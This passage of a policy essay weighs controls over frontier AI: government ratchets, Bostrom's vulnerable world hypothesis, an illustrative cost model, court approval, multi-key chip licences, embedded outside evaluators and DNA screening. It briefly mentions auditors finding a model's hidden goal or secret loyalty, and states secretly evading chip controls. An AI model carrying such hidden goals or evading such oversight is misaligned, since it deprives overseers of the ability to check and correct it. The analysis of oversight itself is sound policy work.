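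Leicht thinks this could happen without anyone planning it. He describes a ratchet, in which each new danger prompts an official to overreach, protests force a partial retreat, and some of the new control remains. At first the government has no formal authority and asks to be consulted. Companies agree because they fear something harsher and are often worried about their own models. He cites the objection to more Mythos users, the request to delay GPT-5.6 and the suspension of Fable 5.

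Executive Order 14409 then gave the National Security Agency a central role. The early access to models under the order is voluntary, but Leicht expects it to change officials' behaviour. Once the agency sees a model before release, it can raise a concern or take longer over its tests. Classification strengthens its position, because intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the information and clearances needed to make decisions. Civilian agencies, Congress and outside researchers gradually lose the ability to correct them.

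The Fable suspension fits this account because Anthropic's promises to the government outlasted the order. The rule on rented chips also fits because, although it replaced a broader scheme, it gave officials a new power over data centres abroad.

Other controls have loosened. Glasswing expanded despite the White House's earlier objection, the government at one point lifted its restriction on H20 chips, and a California judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations. These cases span only a year, which is too short to tell a ratchet from the usual back-and-forth of a new policy. Leicht's account would be stronger if controls outlasted the dangers that prompted them, and weaker if Congress or the courts regularly removed them altogether.

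The American government is also a long way from controlling AI worldwide, because Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download. That makes a global lock-in unlikely for now. The availability of these models gives less protection inside a country, where a government that controlled the data centres, the police and the courts could still use AI to watch its critics.

### The case for central prevention

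The strongest argument for accepting some of these dangers comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

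Nuclear weapons, the main example, require uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce. If people could have made a nuclear explosion with ordinary household materials, governments would have had to ban those materials, and even that might not have saved many cities. Nobody knew before the physics was done that nuclear weapons would be difficult to build.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or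 a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

The range of motives matters because even a few people could cause a disaster with an easy enough weapon. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city and could do so alone, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people. Governments would have to stop each of them beforehand, because deterring most of them would not be enough and punishing them afterwards would achieve little.

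Bostrom thinks neither halting dangerous research nor changing people's motives is likely to work well enough alone, so he examines extremely effective policing and global governance. To show what the policing might require, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software looks for signs of danger and alerts human officers. He uses this system to ask what people would accept if the alternative were the end of civilisation, but he doesn't recommend building it.

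Bostrom also warns that a government could use surveillance meant to prevent catastrophe to crush opposition, and that a global government could make a bad regime permanent everywhere. He argues that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if its builders never intend to use it that way. He thinks it would be unreasonable to feel sure that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

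The argument depends on AI being a black ball, which nobody has shown. With biological weapons, an attacker who has a model's advice must still carry out the physical steps that Barak listed. If those steps remain hard, governments can concentrate on them. The argument becomes much stronger if AI also makes the physical work easy, because governments would then have no later step at which to stop an attacker.

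### Comparing outsiders with controllers

These invented numbers illustrate how the risks trade off. Suppose outsiders carry out ten attacks a year that each do 10 units of harm, for a total of 100. Suppose also that ten controllers each have a 1% chance a year of committing an abuse that does 1,000 units, so their expected harm is also 100. If a restriction cuts the harm from outsiders by 40%, as in the earlier example, total expected harm falls from 200 to 160.

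If the controllers owe their power entirely to the restriction, the total without it would be only 100, so the restriction does more harm than good. In general it is worthwhile when

s × O > N × (p − p₀) × H

In this inequality, s is the share of outsider harm that the restriction removes, and O is total outsider harm without the restriction. N is the number of controllers, H is the harm from one abuse, and p and p₀ are each controller's yearly chance of abuse with and without the restriction. In the starting case, the left side is 40 and the right side is 100. The two sides would be equal if the restriction raised each controller's yearly chance of abuse by only 0.4 percentage points.

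The table changes one assumption at a time, except that its last row builds on the row before it.

| Assumption | Total without restriction | Total with restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 160 |
| Checks cut each controller's chance of abuse to 0.2% | 100 | 80 |
| An abuse lasts 20 years instead of one | 100 | 2,060 |
| Controllers would have a 0.7% chance of abuse anyway | 170 | 160 |
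| Outsiders also have a 1% yearly chance of a 50,000-unit attack | 600 | 460 |
| The same, but the restriction stops only ordinary attacks | 600 | 660 |

Checks on controllers can make a restriction worthwhile even if it stops no more outsiders than before. How easily people can reverse an abuse matters even more. If an abuse does 1,000 units of harm a year and has a chance r of ending each year, it lasts 1/r years on average and does 1,000/r units of harm in total. When r is 5%, the total is 20,000 units, and the expected harm from controllers rises from 100 to 2,000 units a year. If the Pentagon's designation was an abuse, it is among the easier abuses to reverse, since one court ruled against it within six months and the company kept growing. A coup that replaced the courts would be among the hardest to reverse.

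Supporters of restrictions can object that control of AI is becoming concentrated even without restrictions. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, five already hold most of the world's computing power, and no regulator gave Anthropic's founders their 50.1% of the votes. Only the extra risk that a restriction creates should count against it, and in the fourth row that risk is small enough that the restriction is slightly better than having none.

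Releasing a model widely doesn't make everyone equally powerful. A government can download the same open model as a dissident and run thousands of copies of it on police records that the dissident can't access. Wide release removes the advantage of having a model nobody else has, but not the advantages of money, data and force. It would therefore do more against a company that secretly used a superior model than against a surveillance agency that needs only an ordinary one.

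The last two rows cover the case that worries Bostrom, in which a single attack by outsiders outweighs everything else. If the restriction reduces that risk by the same 40% as ordinary attacks, it is clearly worth having. If it stops only the less capable attackers, as several older security measures seem to have done, the most dangerous ones remain and the restriction adds the risk of misuse by its controllers. The value of a control against catastrophic attacks therefore depends mainly on whether it stops the few people who could carry one out.

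It will take a long time to learn from experience how much risk the controllers pose. In the starting case, outsiders attack every year, but there is a 61% chance that ten controllers would go five years without any abuse. A clean record over that time would therefore be weak evidence that the controllers were safe. Meanwhile, the outsider attacks would provide new reasons every year to give controllers more power.

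## Ways to divide control over the safeguards

In the earlier comparison of outsiders and controllers, a restriction that did more harm than good became worthwhile once checks cut each controller's yearly chance of abuse from 1% to 0.2%. Lawmakers could try to achieve this by requiring officials to get someone else's approval or by splitting the keys to a technical control. They could also let outsiders see what controllers do, or regulate the physical steps of an attack instead of the AI model.

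### Who can give the order

Suppose a law lets an official shut down a model that criminals are using in an attack. Lawmakers can add checks to that power without removing it.

| Check | Abuse it hinders | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A judge approves the order first | Orders with no real evidence behind them | Hours or days of delay, and more people see secret evidence |
| Published criteria | New grounds invented for a company that officials dislike | Attackers learn what officials look for |
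| A time limit | Temporary orders that never end | Patient attackers can wait for the order to lapse |
| An appeal | Mistakes and abuses in the first decision | The model stays off meanwhile, or stays on if the appeal suspends the order |
| Separate bodies to test and to order | Test results shaped to fit a decision | Another organisation holds sensitive information |

Making the testers independent of the Commerce Department might have helped in June 2026. According to Anthropic, the department's testers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards, but they worked for the same department that administers export controls. An independent body could have published its findings, and officials would have had to explain why they disagreed.

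Two hypothetical cases show what court approval changes. In the urgent case, attackers are using a hosted model to break into hospitals, causing $10 million of harm an hour until the developer turns it off. An official takes two hours to decide, and a judge takes another 24 hours. In the political case, an official wants to punish a company whose chief executive has criticised the government, and cites a minor jailbreak as the reason. A shutdown would cost the company and its customers $20 million a day.

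| Rule | Urgent case | Political case |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides, and a court ends the order after 45 days | $20 million | $900 million |
| A judge must approve the order first | $260 million | Nothing, if the judge refuses |
| An official acts alone, but the order lapses after three days unless a judge approves it | $20 million | $60 million, if the judge refuses |

The single-official rule makes wrongful shutdowns more likely, because the official can do most of the damage before a judge reviews the reason. The court-order rule makes delay more likely. Compared with the single-official rule, it costs $240 million more in the urgent case and saves $900 million in the political one, so it is better unless urgent cases are almost four times as common as political ones. The three-day order comes close to the better result in both cases. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are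 similar, but they can last fifteen times as long.

Judges make mistakes too, especially when they hear only the government's side. If a judge approved one in five baseless requests, and each approved order lasted 45 days in total, the political case would cost an average of $180 million under the court-order rule and $228 million under the three-day rule, both far below $900 million.

A judge can also refuse an order that was justified. In the earlier jailbreak example, a suspension was worthwhile if officials put the chance of serious danger above 4%. A judge required to find the danger more likely than not would refuse every request where that chance was between 4% and 50%. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi lists a related criticism by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, that Anthropic's draft bill seems to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model.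 A law could require less proof for a three-day order than for a long one.

### Sharing the keys

The sealed chips described earlier could accept a licence only if several states or public bodies had signed it. Officials would find it harder to bypass this requirement than to break a law that requires several people's approval, because they can't easily make a chip accept a licence that lacks the right signatures.

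Suppose three bodies each hold a key and decide independently whether to sign a user's licence. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to sign for a legitimate user and a 20% chance of wrongly signing for a dangerous one.

| Signatures a chip needs to run | Chance of wrongful shutdown | Chance that a dangerous user keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The only key-holder's | 10% | 20% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 49% |
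| Any 2 of 3 | 3% | 10% |
| All 3 | 27% | 0.8% |

If one signature is enough to keep a chip running, the chip stops only when all three bodies refuse to sign. Wrongful shutdowns almost disappear, but any one body can protect a dangerous user. If all three must sign, any one of them can turn the chip off. The 2-of-3 rule makes both wrongful shutdowns and the protection of dangerous users less likely than a single key does, because a mistake takes effect only when two bodies make it.

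That advantage disappears if two of the bodies always vote together, because the third then has no influence and the error rates return to 10% and 20%. Three agencies that answer to the same president would be little better than a single agency.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest different signing rules for different decisions. A licence from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. Changing the rules that chips enforce would require signatures from every state with approval power. This makes it hard for one country to write rules that favour itself, but it also lets the state most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be.

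Because the chips would lock down once their current rules expired, a state could threaten to refuse to sign the next version until the others gave in. The threat would be especially dangerous if that state had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips.

Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group extend the existing rules, which brings back the trade-off in the table. If one state can extend them alone, it can agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep the old ones running in some of its data centres. If two of three states must sign, two can together make demands of the third. A fallback that always allowed small computations would limit the damage. They compare it to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

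Shared keys don't protect people from actions that all the key-holders support. Several governments could each cut off their own dissidents and agree not to sign licences for one another's dissidents. The keys also do little against ordinary misuse because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, the danger often comes from how someone uses the results of a computation, which a chip can't detect. A shutdown would still not take effect until the current licences expired.

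### Evaluators inside the companies

Judges and key-holders need to know what is happening inside an AI company. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work there for weeks or months, with access to unreleased models and internal records. They can find weak safeguards that criminals could exploit, and they might notice if a model has a secret loyalty. In the auditing experiment described earlier, only the teams with inside access found the model's hidden goal.

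On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four research groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out Anthropic's terms. The main accounts of OpenAI's terms are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the long extracts reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

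| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data or model architecture | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A few models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
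| What the company can withhold from publication | Narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly question each redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single large training run. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the company's management will see findings that the public can't.

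OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but Transluce also says that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

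The scope of these assessments limits how well they can check those who control the safeguards. thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments examines whether the company follows its own safety commitments. They look for misbehaviour by models rather than by executives. At Anthropic, METR can't see customer data, so it would struggle to tell whether an approved organisation was abusing Mythos.

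METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an earlier review separate from the embedded scheme, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

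The public would probably not have heard of that disagreement without METR's right to publish, though readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

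METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, and that Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't yet exist. An evaluator that depends on a company for income, or needs its permission for future access, has a reason not to offend it.

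The companies also decide how much freedom to give evaluators. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic still requires its newest evaluators to get approval before publishing. A law could set minimum terms, fund evaluations through a levy on developers, and have a regulator choose the evaluators.

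### Controls close to the physical harm

A person who has used AI to plan a biological attack still has to obtain the biological material, whichever model gave the advice. Many companies that make DNA and RNA to order therefore screen requests. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that these companies compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then fill, delay or refuse the order.

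The United States doesn't require every provider to screen DNA orders. The Trump administration dropped a Biden-era screening framework in 2025 and promised a more enforceable replacement. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new federal policy covers only federally funded science, and Congress would have to act to cover everyone else. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have a bill that would make federal agencies act on screening, and the House has a narrower bill. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening.

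Checking DNA sequences is also becoming harder. According to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), a federal standard was due to change on 13 October from catching sequences that resemble known threats to catching those that could do something dangerous. The government had promised guidance on how to apply the new standard before then but had not issued any by 2 October.

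Foreign providers are another gap. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and ChinaTalk warns that customers could send their orders wherever the rules are loosest. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the United States could spread screening abroad by requiring it of providers that sell to American customers.

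Gaps in screening matter more when attackers know where they are. Suppose 90% of providers screen orders, and each of those catches 90% of dangerous ones. Someone who chose a provider at random would succeed 19% of the time, while someone who knew which providers didn't screen would succeed every time.

Blocked users can therefore still switch providers to avoid screening, but they have much less reason to switch AI models, because they face the same check after moving from a closed model to an open one. The check also keeps working after a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, when licences and shutdown orders can do very little.

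Screening orders for genetic sequences gives the people who control it much less power over everyone else than controlling a general-purpose AI model would. A screening company learns who orders which sequences, but it can't see what people ask a chatbot or switch off anyone's AI. A corrupt official could delay a rival's research or leak its designs, which would be serious but would affect far fewer people. Screening also slows legitimate laboratories somewhat, and governments may need to keep parts of the criteria secret so that people can't use them to identify dangerous sequences.

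Cyberattacks have no equivalent delivery to inspect. The nearest substitute is to secure the systems that attackers target. This works whatever tool attackers use, but it requires action from millions of organisations instead of a limited number of suppliers.

### When a government overrides the checks

A determined government can get around all of these arrangements. It can change the law, appoint compliant judges or ignore the ones it has, and order companies to expel their evaluators. It may not need to go that far. For example, the Pentagon lost to Anthropic under one law but kept its designation under another.

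Older checks on American officials have a mixed record. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. A time limit is weak if the person it restrains can extend it alone, so a judge or legislature should have to approve renewals.

Court approval can be weak too. The secret US court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance rejected only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Officials may have revised or withdrawn the worst applications first, so the court was not necessarily approving whatever it received. But the court usually heard only from the government. When Anthropic could argue its case in open court, a judge ruled against the Pentagon within six months. If a hearing must be secret, a lawyer with security clearance could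 argue for the company.

Shared keys are harder to override, but a state that can make its own chips could leave the arrangement by making chips without the controls. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually enough for other states to react. Courts can also give a government's opponents more time, because a government that defies a ruling shows the public what it is doing.

Embedded evaluators have the least protection. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep them, so a company that wanted to hide an abuse could let its agreements with them lapse. A government that took control of DNA screening, by contrast, would gain hardly any control over how people use AI.
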